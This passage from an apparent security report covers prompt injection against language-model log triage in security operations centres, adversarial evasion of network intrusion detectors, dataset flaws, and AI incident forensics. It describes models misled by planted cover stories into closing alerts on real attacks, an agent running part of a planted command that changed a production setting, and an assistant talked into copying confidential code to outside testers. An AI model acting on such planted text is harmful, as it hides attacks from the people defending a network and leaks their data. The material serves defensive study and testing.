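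Sonnet flagged planted text in 71.9% of trials, far more often than most other models. But recognising an attack didn't always prevent damage. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed the obviously malicious part of a planted command, then ran the rest and changed a production setting. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although they caught the same texts outside a log.

Canale's tests of Gemini 4 are more recent and include an adaptive attacker. Fixed instructions planted in the logs didn't make Gemini 4 close any additional attacks. Canale then had another model repeatedly write text for the fields an attacker controls, with only the verdict as feedback. Without any planted text, Gemini 4 had already closed 4 of the 28 attacks in this test. The adaptive attacker got it to close four of the other 24 (17%), all at the first attempt. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a smaller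 model, closed 19 of 46 attacks without planted text, and the attacker got it to close 56% of the other 27 within eight attempts.

The attacker-written texts that misled models were cover stories, such as one describing a suspicious program as approved maintenance. Telling a model to treat every field as data doesn't solve this, because a cover story is false data rather than an instruction. Gemini 4 missed as many attacks through ordinary misjudgement as through manipulation.

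In *The blind sentinel*, the Emerging Evaluations Project reports that attacks using planted text succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs in which five open models summarised security logs.

### Attacks on real security tools

Attackers have already tried to influence security software that uses language models. Koi Security found a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, that contained a sentence in which the attacker told any AI reader that the code was safe. The program never used the sentence. The Hacker News (2025) reported that someone uploaded the package in February 2024 and that it had been downloaded 18,988 times. The download count is not evidence that the sentence misled a scanner. Koi Security's scanner flagged the package because of the sentence.

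*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, June 2026) describes a sample of the Shai-Hulud malware containing text meant to trigger a model's safety rules, so that the model refuses to continue before it reaches the malicious code. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) concludes that this can work against poorly designed scanners that rely on a model first, but that signatures and behavioural checks still catch the malware.

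A model's refusal helps the attacker if the scanner treats it as "nothing found" and lets the file through. A safer scanner holds the file for another check whenever the model refuses or gives an unusable answer. Conventional checks should run first, so that attackers can't overload reviewers with files that cause refusals.

Mandiant has linked prompt injection to a known criminal group, TeamPCP, which used it in software supply-chain attacks in early 2026. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* summarises a later edition of Mandiant's report, which describes prompt injection, among other techniques, against AI coding assistants and model-based security scanners. The article names no affected scanner and gives no success rate. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the group's attacks in more detail, including the compromise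 of the vulnerability scanner Trivy, but doesn't mention prompt injection against scanners. Mandiant's account is therefore good evidence that criminals have tried the technique, but not that it worked.

The npm package and the Shai-Hulud sample targeted tools that read code, not network logs, but log readers have the same weakness because they also process text written by attackers. As with evasion, a successful injection into a SOC's log reader would lead to a closed alert, so few cases would be discovered.

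### Keeping untrusted text apart

If a SOC can't remove outside text, it should keep that text separate and label its origin. Marking fields inside the prompt is a start, but text with imitated structure still corrupted 75% of summaries. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues that the software around the model should attach the labels, because attackers can forge labels inside the text. In a study the paper reviews, one planted line defeated a simple check of the text's origin in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.

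Summaries also have to keep the labels. If a model summarises an attack as approved maintenance and a second agent reads only the summary, the attacker's claim appears to come from the SOC's own assistant. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which stored notes lost such limits on a claim's authority in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Storing a label with each note eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

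It is better to summarise trusted and untrusted records separately. A cautious system gives each summary the trust level of its least trusted source, so a single field from an outside source would make a whole incident report untrusted if the report mixed the two.

Filters do a poor job of blocking planted text. In *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026), a rule-based filter caught only 3 of 20 injection attempts. A match still suggests an attack, because ordinary customers have little reason to write instructions to a SOC's software. The SOC should escalate the alert and keep the original log entry as evidence.

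### Requiring evidence before an alert is closed

Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields that support any "harmless" verdict, but citations alone aren't enough. Canale's system required them, and its model never cited an event missing from the evidence, yet it still closed alerts about real attacks.

Software should therefore check whether the attacker could have written the cited field. A suspicious program's own description shouldn't count as evidence that the program is approved maintenance. If the description includes a ticket number, the software can look up the ticket and check that it covers the right machine and time.

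Tsegai and colleagues' own system, AIDA, requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. A separate agent challenges each proposed decision, and another judges the result. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five ordinary designs. Asking an agent to review its own work instead made decisions worse. One such method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

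The test was easier than it appears from these figures. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so escalating every alert from those rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts. The results also concern ordinary mistakes, not mistakes caused by text an attacker planted in the logs. A challenger that reads the same planted text could be misled as well.

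As with blocking, how sure a SOC should be before closing an alert depends on the cost of a mistake. If a review costs $10 and a missed attack costs $50,000, closing the alert without a review makes sense only if the probability of an attack is below 10/50,000, or 0.02%.

Training can push a model far from this threshold. Canale trained a small model with rewards of 1 point for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, 0.5 for sending an attack to review and 0 for sending a false alarm to review. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it has a higher average reward than sending it to review when (1 − p) − p > 0.5p, or when p is below 40%. After this training, the model closed 43% to 86% of alerts about unfamiliar attack types, up from 36%. Canale considers the reward a likely explanation for the increase but couldn't test it directly.

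It is safer to let a fixed policy decide in advance which alerts the model may close. In Canale's complete system, high-risk alerts went straight to analysts. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and only 25 depended on Gemini 4. It lost none of these while reducing false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, but it lost four attacks in three further simulations. The policy also required high confidence before the model could close an alert. This is weak protection on its own, because the small models that Canale trained gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer.

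The adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks from the complete system and failed each time. In two cases Gemini 4 closed the alert that the attacker had manipulated, but another alert about the same attack remained open. Seven attacks are too few to rule out that the attacker would succeed about a third of the time. The policy can't help with attacks that never raise an alert, and the system detected only 17% of attacks of types that the developer had not used to tune its rules.

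### Limiting tools and requiring approval

An agent with no tool for changing a system can't carry out a repair command planted in a log, even if it ignores its instructions. In the LogJack tests, telling agents only to report stopped most of them from running the planted command, but Llama 3.3 still ran it in 30% of trials. For agents that need to make changes, Shah recommends a separate check that allows read-only commands, requires a person to approve changes, and blocks commands that alter permissions or give general control of a machine.

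Attackers can also misuse permissions that look narrow. Help Net Security describes a test in which Mandiant's staff told a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The assistant then copied confidential code to the testers' account on GitHub, a site the company had approved. The company should have approved only its own GitHub account.

An agent should never accept an approval that it finds in a log or ticket. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that manage networks, includes fake approvals, fake emergencies and false claims of security authority. Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing approvals outside the prompt, where the agent can't change them, and recording how often each one has been used. Each approval should cover one specific action, so an attacker can't reuse it for another.

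The person who approves an action needs to know where the idea came from. If an agent proposes installing an older database version based only on an error message that an outsider triggered, the request should show this prominently. Otherwise, the correct technical details the agent adds may convince the reviewer to approve it.

Approval also takes time. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment stopped 17 attacks with a median delay of 8.9 minutes and left people with 6 reviews a day. Having a person review every alert stopped 32 attacks, but raised the median delay to 28.7 minutes and the workload to 76 reviews a day. Two of the 16 automatic actions per day affected harmless activity. The caps and expiry times described earlier for automatic blocking also limit such mistakes. A SOC might let an agent isolate one laptop for an hour without approval, but require approval before it changes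 software, permissions or the logging system.

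## Testing whether a protection works

Most results for the protections described so far come from tests on recorded traffic, manipulated by a program that the protection's own developers chose. A protection can do well in such a test and still fail on a live network, because the recording may contain errors, the manipulated traffic may be impossible to send, or the simulated attacker may never have responded to the defence.

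### Errors and shortcuts in common datasets

CIC-IDS2017 is one of the most widely used datasets for intrusion detection. Its creators simulated ordinary activity and attacks on a test network over five days, then used the program CICFlowMeter to turn the packets into about 2.8 million labelled flows. For *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen went back to the original packets and had to rebuild or relabel more than 20% of the data.

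One error was that CICFlowMeter ended a flow at the first FIN packet, although a TCP connection closes only when both sides have sent one. It turned the leftover packets into a separate flow, usually of two packets, with the same label as the original. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset. A detector could score well by recognising them, even though they contain no part of the attack.

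A labelling error had a clearer effect on scores. The creators labelled every flow between an attacker and a victim during a set period as an attack, even if the flow contained nothing harmful. In the botnet recording, the controlling machine refused about two in three connections from the infected machines, so most flows labelled "bot" carried no botnet traffic. Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest on the data before and after their corrections.

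| Version of the data | Botnet flows | Botnet flows caught | F1 for botnet | Accuracy on all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,956 | 45% | 0.60 | 99% |
| Leftovers rejoined to their connections | 2,208 | 40% | 0.53 | 99% |
| Failed connections relabelled as harmless | 738 | 99% | 0.99 | 99% |

Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem because botnet flows made up less than a thousandth of the data. The original model had learned to treat reset packets, which marked refused connections in this data, as a sign of a bot. After the correction, the absence of reset packets became an important sign of a bot. The new score of 0.99 may therefore depend partly on another shortcut, and it is weak evidence of how well the model would detect botnets that behave differently.

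Researchers have since found more flaws. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order and unlabelled attacks. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) extended the search to the successor dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists corrected versions of both datasets.

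Even corrected data needs cleaning. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, removed 384,746 exact duplicates from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, about 18% of its usable flows. Splitting the data at random without removing duplicates can put copies of the same flow in both the training and test sets, and a model that has only memorised them will appear to detect attacks.

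NSL-KDD is a corrected version of the KDD Cup 1999 dataset. Its creators removed redundant records and records that appeared in both the training and the test set. *Intrusion Detection with Machine Learning Using Open-Sourced Datasets* (2021) also cites an older criticism that simulated data of this kind does not represent real networks. Removing duplicates does not address that criticism or the age of the traffic.

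A further difficulty with UNSW-NB15 is that different programs can compute different values for the same feature from the same packets, as *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) points out. A detector trained on the published features may therefore misjudge the values that an operator's own sensor computes, even for the same traffic. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) describes how researchers used a different program to rebuild flows from the original packets of UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017.

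Two scores on the same dataset may not be comparable. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the number of flows per class that different papers reported for CIC-IDS2017 and found that no two papers matched. Some researchers had merged classes, and others had left some out.

### Ten common pitfalls

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes ten mistakes that make security models look better than they are. The examples in the table apply them to network detection.

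| Pitfall | Example in network detection |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | One small test network stands in for all networks |
| Inaccurate labels | Failed connections count as botnet traffic |
| Data snooping | The model trains on traffic recorded after the test traffic |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns the attacker's address instead of the attack |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers choose the alarm threshold on the test data |
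| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody tries a simple method for comparison |
| Inappropriate performance measures | A paper reports only accuracy |
| Base-rate fallacy | A paper ignores how rare attacks are when it interprets false positives |
| Laboratory-only evaluation | The detector never meets the variety of live traffic |
| Inappropriate threat model | The test has no attacker, or one who ignores the defence |

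Arp and colleagues looked for these pitfalls in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias at least partly affected 90% of the papers, and data snooping 73%. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems.

To show how results can mislead without a baseline, Arp and colleagues re-examined a test of Kitsune, the anomaly detector that Han and colleagues and NetMasquerade later attacked. The test used a recording of a botnet spreading among twelve devices. They compared Kitsune with a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window and flags unusually high or low counts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the hostile packets, while Kitsune caught 88.2%. All harmless activity in the recording appears to stop when the attack begins, so counting packets is enough to tell the two apart. Arp and colleagues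 do not suggest that the rule would find a botnet on a live network.

### Manipulated traffic that no network could carry

*SoK* (2023) illustrates this problem with Slowloris, an attack that exhausts a web server by holding many connections open. In the example, the server closes any connection after 30 seconds of inactivity, and the attack sends packets 20 to 30 seconds apart. A program that edits features might produce three altered versions of the attack, all of which a detector classifies as harmless.

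In one version, the delays range from 22 to 28 seconds, and the attack still works. In another, they range from 18 to 32 seconds, so the server closes the connection during the longest gap. In the third, the minimum delay is 26 seconds and the maximum is 24, which is impossible. A test that edits only the feature table counts all three as successful evasions, although only the first could harm the server. In *SoK*'s terms, the impossible version lacks validity and the harmless one lacks coherence.

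Zaro measured how often altered flows break the arithmetic rules that link their features. For example, bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. All unaltered test flows satisfied eight such rules, but 74% to 93% of altered flows violated at least one, depending on the type and size of the change.

When Zaro recalculated the dependent features after every change, the results barely changed for tree-based models and shifted by up to about three percentage points for neural networks. The impossible flows had therefore not distorted the conclusions much in this case. But Zaro did not test whether real packets could produce the altered flows, or whether the attacks would still do harm.

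### Attacks that transfer, and attackers who do not adapt

An attack transfers if traffic designed to mislead one model also misleads another. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, September 2026) tested this on 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several older datasets. Alatawi used eight methods to alter the features of hostile flows until they misled one neural network, then gave the altered flows to fifteen detectors, including that network.

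The three most successful methods had median success rates of 82% to 88% across the detectors. On a test set that mixed altered and unaltered attacks, the detectors caught 67% of attacks on average, down from 87%. The random forest dropped from 97% to 65%, while LightGBM, also based on decision trees, dropped only from 98% to 87%. Given the make-up of the test set, about 71% of the altered flows got past the random forest and 25% got past LightGBM.

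Alatawi then compared defences. Combining undefended models, either by vote or with a further model, still let 52% to 60% of the altered flows through. Adversarial training reduced the average share getting through to 25%, and an adversarially trained ensemble reduced it to 3%. The abstract gives the starting average as 41%, but the body of the paper gives 56%, and only 56% fits the detection rates above.

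The 3% offers limited reassurance, because the ensemble had trained on flows altered by the same eight methods against the same neural network. A second model could identify which method had altered a flow 97% of the time, so each method leaves a recognisable trace, and the ensemble may have learned those traces. Nobody attacked the ensemble itself. The paper also reports that the ensemble correctly recognised an average of 98% of each class across three classes (its balanced accuracy). This allows for a false-positive rate of up to 6%, or 600,000 false alarms a day on a network with 10 million flows a day.

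Zaro's results show that testing a detector only with transferred attacks, which are designed against a different model, can make it look much more robust than it is. With large changes to the features, one neural network caught 76% of the transferred flows but only 22% of those designed against it directly. It caught 19% when the attacker adjusted each flow by repeatedly checking the score the network gave it.

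### Why robustness rankings disagree

In June 2026, *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* compared three detectors on 1.2 million flows from a network of household and other small devices. The researchers shifted all 30 features by up to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 of their usual spread. They designed the changes against each neural network, but tested the random forest with changes designed against one of the neural networks. The table shows the share of flows that each detector assigned to the correct class, out of twelve.

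| Detector | Unaltered | Change of 0.01, one step | Change of 0.01, 40 steps | Change of 0.1, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |
| LSTM (a network designed for sequences) | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| Network described as convolutional | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |

The forest's 26.8% is almost exactly the share of harmless flows in the test, so it probably labelled nearly everything harmless. The paper concludes that the most accurate model can be the most fragile and recommends the third detector for live use.

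Zaro found the opposite for random forests. With changes of up to 0.2 on a comparable scale, a random forest still caught 99.7% of hostile flows, and an exact search found hardly any change within that limit that could evade it. The studies used different datasets and measures, but the difference in features probably better explains the conflicting results. Zaro removed addresses and times and let the attacker alter only 42 of 82 features, while the June study kept each flow's identifier and timestamp and let the attacker alter both. If each attack in a recording takes place at a set time, a forest can learn the times instead of the attacks, and a tiny shift in the timestamp then changes its answer. Neither study tested this explanation, but the weakness may come from the timestamp, so an operator should not reject random forests because of it.

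The June study also measured robustness by category of attack. The F1 score for reconnaissance, such as scanning for open ports, fell by up to 78%, while the score for password guessing fell by as little as 0.04%. To explain such differences, the study gives each class a robustness score, which is the average distance between flows of that class. The calculation does not use the detector, so the score cannot show which attacks a given detector would miss.

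Measuring each category separately is still worthwhile, because an average can hide a category that the detector misses entirely. Zaro also left one category at a time out of the training data.

| Detector | Known attacks caught | Manipulated known attacks caught | Attacks of a new category caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (combined decision trees) | 100% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
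| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The two tree-based models were equally robust to manipulation, but one caught nearly twice as many new attacks as the other. A high robustness figure therefore does not mean that a detector will recognise new attacks.

### A sound test, step by step

1. State what the attacker knows, controls and can observe. "An outsider with 10,000 devices who sees only whether traffic gets through" is specific enough to test. Arp and colleagues also recommend testing against an attacker with full knowledge where possible, because secrecy may not last.

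2. Change packets instead of a feature table, and send them to an isolated copy of the service through the same type of sensor that the live system uses. Count an evasion only if the traffic still harms the copy. If the test can change only features, recalculate the dependent ones and describe the result as an estimate.

3. Let the attacker adapt. The testers should know the defence and design their attack against the whole system, including any filter or check for manipulation. They first need to show that the attack defeats the unprotected detector, which the adaptive test of AMDS failed to do. They should then keep increasing the effort until the success rate stops rising. Zaro, for example, extended one search from two passes to five and wrote another specifically for decision trees.

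4. Fix the false-positive rate before comparing detectors, and set each threshold on harmless traffic that is not part of the test. Scores that average over all thresholds can mislead. On port scans that it had never seen, XGBoost scored 0.949 out of 1 on such a measure, yet it caught only 10% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even that rate would be too high for most networks.

5. Test on traffic from a later period and from another network, without adjusting the threshold. When Zaro trained on the earlier part of the five-day recording and tested on the rest, the false-positive rate rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. Zaro also used a second dataset but trained new models on it, which repeats the experiment without showing whether a trained detector works elsewhere. Each test needs several runs with different training samples. The transformer caught 88% of flows from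 an unfamiliar botnet in one run and none in the other four.

6. Record what evasion costs the attacker in probes, time, machines and lost bandwidth. A protection that raises the number of probes from 1,000 to 100,000 may be useful even if the attacker eventually succeeds, especially if the operator retrains the detector in the meantime.

7. Follow each decision through to the final action. For a DDoS defence, measure whether customers could still use the service, how long the filter took to act and how many customers it blocked. A detector may recognise 95% of a flood's flows, but if the remaining 5% are enough to overwhelm the server, the defence has failed. Conversely, a disguised flood may get past the detector but arrive too slowly to do damage.

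### When more detection is worth more false alarms

Suppose a new defence raises the detection of manipulated traffic from 40% to 90%, but raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. On the network with 10 million flows a day, of which 1,000 are hostile, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to 50,000 a day. Reviewing the extra 40,000 at one minute each would take about 667 hours a day, which would require about 83 more people working eight-hour shifts.

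The benefit depends on how many flows attackers manipulate. Let m be that number, H the harm prevented by catching one more of them, and c the cost of a false alarm. The trade is worthwhile if

0.5 · m · H > 40,000 · c

| Situation, per 10 million flows | Extra hostile flows caught | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra flow caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day, all 1,000 hostile flows manipulated | 500 | 40,000 | 80 |
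| Normal day, 10 hostile flows manipulated | 5 | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| Flood, nine in ten flows hostile and manipulated | 4,500,000 | 4,000 | 0.001 |

If a false alarm costs $1 of an analyst's time and attackers manipulate all 1,000 flows, the defence is worthwhile on a normal day only if each extra flow caught prevents more than $80 of harm. If they manipulate only ten, each must prevent more than $8,000. A bank's payment system may still meet that higher threshold, but public web pages are unlikely to. If the system blocks flows instead of alerting staff, c is the cost of turning away a legitimate connection, which may be much higher. During a flood, the defence stops more than 1,000 extra hostile flows for every extra legitimate one it blocks.

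An operator can therefore switch the defence on when traffic totals show a flood, and otherwise apply it only to the most valuable systems. If those systems receive 1% of the traffic, the extra false alarms fall to about 400 a day, which one person could review in under seven hours.

The gain from 40% to 90% may also be smaller than it seems. The old detector would catch more if it too flagged 0.5% of harmless flows. If lowering its threshold that far raised its detection rate to 85%, the new defence would account for only five of the fifty percentage points. An intrusion also usually consists of more than one flow. If the old detector had an independent 40% chance of catching each of ten flows, it would catch at least one 99.4% of the time, leaving the new defence little to add. But flows that share a disguise tend to be caught or missed together, so the operator needs to measure how many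 whole attacks each detector misses, as well as how many flows.

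## Analysing an incident that involves an AI component

An investigator looking into a real incident has to use whatever records remain to work out which flows were hostile and which version of the detector scored them, whereas researchers running a test already know both.

### Why wrong decisions are hard to trace

Ordinary software often stops and writes an error message when it fails, but a detector that gives a hostile flow a harmless score writes the same kind of log entry as it would for a customer's traffic. The error may therefore go unnoticed until the damage appears weeks later.

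By the time an incident is analysed, the operator may have replaced the model that was running when it happened. After a month of weekly retraining, that model is four versions old, and some systems change much faster. Cloudflare (2025) describes a bot-detection model for which it publishes a new list of features every few minutes. Scoring an old flow with the current model shows only how that model would treat it now.

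A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce its output. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) therefore recommends keeping the model's raw output.

Different causes can produce the same symptom. Suppose false alarms at the online shop triple overnight. An attacker may be provoking them, a new app may have changed normal traffic, or a software update may have switched from recording delays in seconds to milliseconds. CoSAI recommends measuring how far a model's inputs and outputs shift over time, but says a large shift could mean either poisoning or a change in the environment.

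### Evidence to keep

Most of the useful records exist only if the operator decided to keep them before the incident.

| Evidence | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, baseline and feature-measuring software | What produced the score? |
| The alarm threshold and its past values | Would the same score have raised an alarm a day earlier? |
| Snapshots of the training data, with the source of each example | What did the model learn from, and who supplied it? |
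| Features and scores of all flows, and packets for some of them | Did the system measure the traffic correctly? |
| Prompts, retrieved documents, raw answers and tool calls | What did a language model read, and what did it do? |
| Actions taken, and who or what approved them | Which users did the decision affect? |
| Changes to connected systems, such as databases | What else changed shortly before the incident? |

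CoSAI's framework lists a dozen fields to log for a model, including the user, the model version, the tools called and an identifier that links related events across systems. Its response plan covers language models and agents, so the list omits alarm thresholds and flow features, which the operator of a network detector has to add.

Storage limits what an operator can keep. On the network with 10 million flows a day, 80 features of four bytes each take 320 bytes per flow. With the score, time and version numbers, a day's records fit in about 4 gigabytes. If an average flow carries 50 kilobytes, keeping all packets would take 500 gigabytes a day.

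The operator could keep packets for every flow that raised an alarm and for a random 1% of the rest. The random sample matters because an attack that evades detection raises no alarm. The sample would probably miss a single hostile flow, but it would have about a 63% chance of including at least one flow from an attack of 100 flows.

Operators also need to keep some records longer than others. A week of packets may be enough to investigate a flood, but gradual poisoning can take months, so training snapshots have to be kept longer. CoSAI advises operators to decide how long to keep records when they design the system. Copies should be stored where neither attackers nor the retraining process can reach them. Operators can later check whether a copy has been altered by using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file.

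### Which questions investigators can answer

*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani et al., 2026) presents a model of AI forensics that sorts evidence by where it originates. It divides the life of an AI system into seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, integration into a larger product, deployment, and use. The stages have no fixed order, because an investigator might otherwise examine the stage where the crime occurred and ignore the later ones.

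For each question an investigator might ask, they judged whether existing techniques can extract an answer from the evidence. The table gives the judgements that matter most for a detector or a SOC's language model.

| Question | Techniques for analysing the evidence |
|---|---|
| When did the abnormal behaviour begin? | Established |
| Did someone replace the model during deployment? | Established |
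| What actions did the AI system take? | Established |
| What state was the data in when the developer acquired it? | Need adapting |
| How did the data change during preparation? | Need adapting, or new ones if another AI system processed the data |
| How did the data affect the finished model? | New ones needed |
| Did someone alter the training parameters, and with what effect? | New ones needed |
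| What is the model meant to do, and what can it do? | New ones needed |
| Which input caused the system to act as it did? | New ones needed |

An investigator may be able to show that someone added 100 flows to the training data, but not that those flows caused the detector to miss an attack. A model that clearly errs on one pattern may still have no backdoor. Staeves and colleagues point out that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether someone introduced a property deliberately or it arose by accident in training. Searching the data for tampering is also difficult, because datasets are too large to read and automated anomaly detection is too unreliable.

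Methods for explaining a model's decisions exist, but nobody has evaluated their value as forensic evidence. Most of these methods need valid inputs, which the investigator may not have, and their results have an unknown margin of error.

Staeves and colleagues therefore recommend starting with governance records, such as test results, audits and version histories, and examining the model itself only as a last resort. They tested their scheme on the public file of the US investigation into the 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving test car. Of the 30 items they took from it, 26 were governance records, which supports the advice. But none of the 30 came from data acquisition, data preparation, model development or deployment, so the test gives little evidence of whether the scheme's list of evidence for those stages is complete.

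Replaying a decision can help show whether planted text caused it. Suppose a SOC's language model closed an alert after reading a log entry that contained a cover story. The investigator runs the same version of the model 50 times with the cover story and 50 times without it. If the model closes the alert 45 times with the text and 5 times without, about 40 of the 45 closures happened because of the text. The probability that the text caused the original closure is therefore roughly eight in nine, provided the rest of the prompt is identical. The investigator can't run this test if the provider has since withdrawn that version.

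### From containment to checking the damage

To limit the damage, the operator should first stop retraining, so that the model doesn't learn from the incident, and remove a suspect model's ability to block traffic or change systems. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, because steps such as resetting an agent's memory erase evidence. During a flood, the operator may not have time to make copies first, but can start with steps that destroy no evidence, such as filtering traffic with simpler rules while keeping the suspect model intact on an isolated machine.

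Someone must have the authority to take a model offline at any hour. In CoSAI's example, the incident commander is accountable for doing so, engineers carry it out, and legal staff are consulted. An operator that sells protection may also need a way to switch off the model for a single customer.

Next, investigators preserve evidence that may soon be lost. They suspend automatic deletion, copy the model and its settings, and save the logs of connected systems. They should also compare the clocks of these systems, because a two-minute error can make a cause appear to come after its effect.

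They can then replay recorded traffic on the version that was in service, an older version and the current one. The hostile flow from the first worked example scored about 4.5 on the original baseline and 2.4 on the poisoned one, against an alarm threshold of 3. The table also includes the disguised version of the flow and two invented failures.

| Score in the log | Replay on the version in service | Replay on an older version | Likely explanation |
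|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | The attacker disguised the flow, or the detector has always missed such flows |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.5 | The baseline changed between the two versions |
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | The live software failed to measure or score the flow properly |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | The model worked, but the threshold or the response did not |

If the current version also scores the flow at 2.4, the same attack would still pass. Replaying stored features cannot reveal an error in how the sensor measured the packets, so investigators also need to recalculate the features from some of the stored packets.

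A changed baseline may still result from poisoning, drift or a faulty update. The effects of a faulty update should appear soon after it is installed, in all traffic that passes through the updated component, whoever sent it. If the records don't fit that pattern, retraining without the largest contributors, as described earlier, can help tell poisoning from drift.

Ready-made procedures give limited help with this analysis. In CoSAI's sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data, software scans the data for unusual distributions or labels, and then a person reviews the anomaly scores. The playbook's example threshold of 0.85 would not catch gradual poisoning by an attacker who keeps every example's score below it.

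The most convincing test is to reverse one suspected change on a small part of the traffic. If the errors stop there and continue everywhere else, the change is almost certainly involved. But an incident can have two causes, such as a faulty update and an attacker who exploits it, so investigators should check whether the change explains all the errors.

To restore the service, the operator needs a version of the model from before the damage. This version is easy to identify after a sudden fault but hard to identify after slow poisoning, when last month's version may be corrupted too. Staff can test successively older versions on trusted traffic, but a version with a backdoor may pass, so they should also check which data each version was trained on. CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack after a repair and returning to service in phases. Staff should resume retraining only after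 removing the suspect data.

Finally, investigators look for other wrong decisions by the faulty version. If it was in service for ten days, it scored 100 million flows on the example network. A detector that handles 5,000 flows per second could rescore them in about five and a half hours. Staff would then review only the flows on which the restored and faulty versions disagree, starting with those to the most valuable systems. They should look for wrongly blocked customers as well as missed attacks, and remove any lasting blocks or training labels that resulted from the errors. The legal deadlines for reporting may expire before this work is complete.

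### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's Bot Management uses a model to score every web request by how likely it is to come from a bot. Customers can block requests based on that score. The model depends on a feature file, which lists the features it should use. Cloudflare generated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions in the database from which Cloudflare built this file. The change let users see details of underlying tables that had been hidden from them. The program that built the feature file queried a table's columns without specifying the database, so it now received duplicates. The model used about 60 features. The software reserved memory for features in advance and therefore had a limit of 200, which the new file exceeded.

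Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size and explicitly states that it contained more than 200 features. Doubling the 60 features that the model used would give only 120, so either the file grew much more than that or it already listed more features than the model used. The company doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that handles requests on their behalf. The new version did not handle the error and crashed, so visitors saw error pages. The old version returned no errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots by score would have turned away many legitimate visitors, while those who didn't use the score noticed nothing.

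| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors appear on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32–13:05 | Staff investigate Workers KV, a storage service, and try to relieve it |
| 13:05 | Workers KV and a login service switch to the older proxy, which reduces the impact |
| 13:37 | Staff, now confident that the feature file is the trigger, focus on restoring an earlier one |
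| 14:24 | They stop distributing new files, and a test with the old file succeeds |
| 14:30 | The old file is in use worldwide, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | The last affected services recover |

An attack seemed likely, partly because the network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal error. It did so because engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and only the updated parts produced bad feature files. Once they had updated the whole cluster, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

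Cloudflare's status page also went down, even though it runs entirely on infrastructure outside Cloudflare. This led some staff to think an attacker might be targeting both the page and Cloudflare's own network. Cloudflare calls the page's failure a coincidence and doesn't give the cause. A status page may attract far more visitors than usual during an outage, so its failure is weaker evidence of an attack than it seems.

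Staff also knew that the Aisuru botnet had recently launched very large attacks, and they worried in their internal chat that this was another one. The suspicion was reasonable, but an attack could explain almost any failure. Other symptoms were misleading too. Workers KV was failing because it depended on the proxy, yet it looked like the cause. Responses slowed because the tools that recorded details of each error were using so much processing power, but a flood attack can cause the same slowdown.

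The test at 14:24 showed that the file had caused the outage. Systems recovered when they received the old version, and most traffic recovered after Cloudflare installed it everywhere. Changing the list of features would not have stopped a DDoS attack. The file had grown because of the database query, and the temporary recoveries happened because the cluster was being updated gradually.

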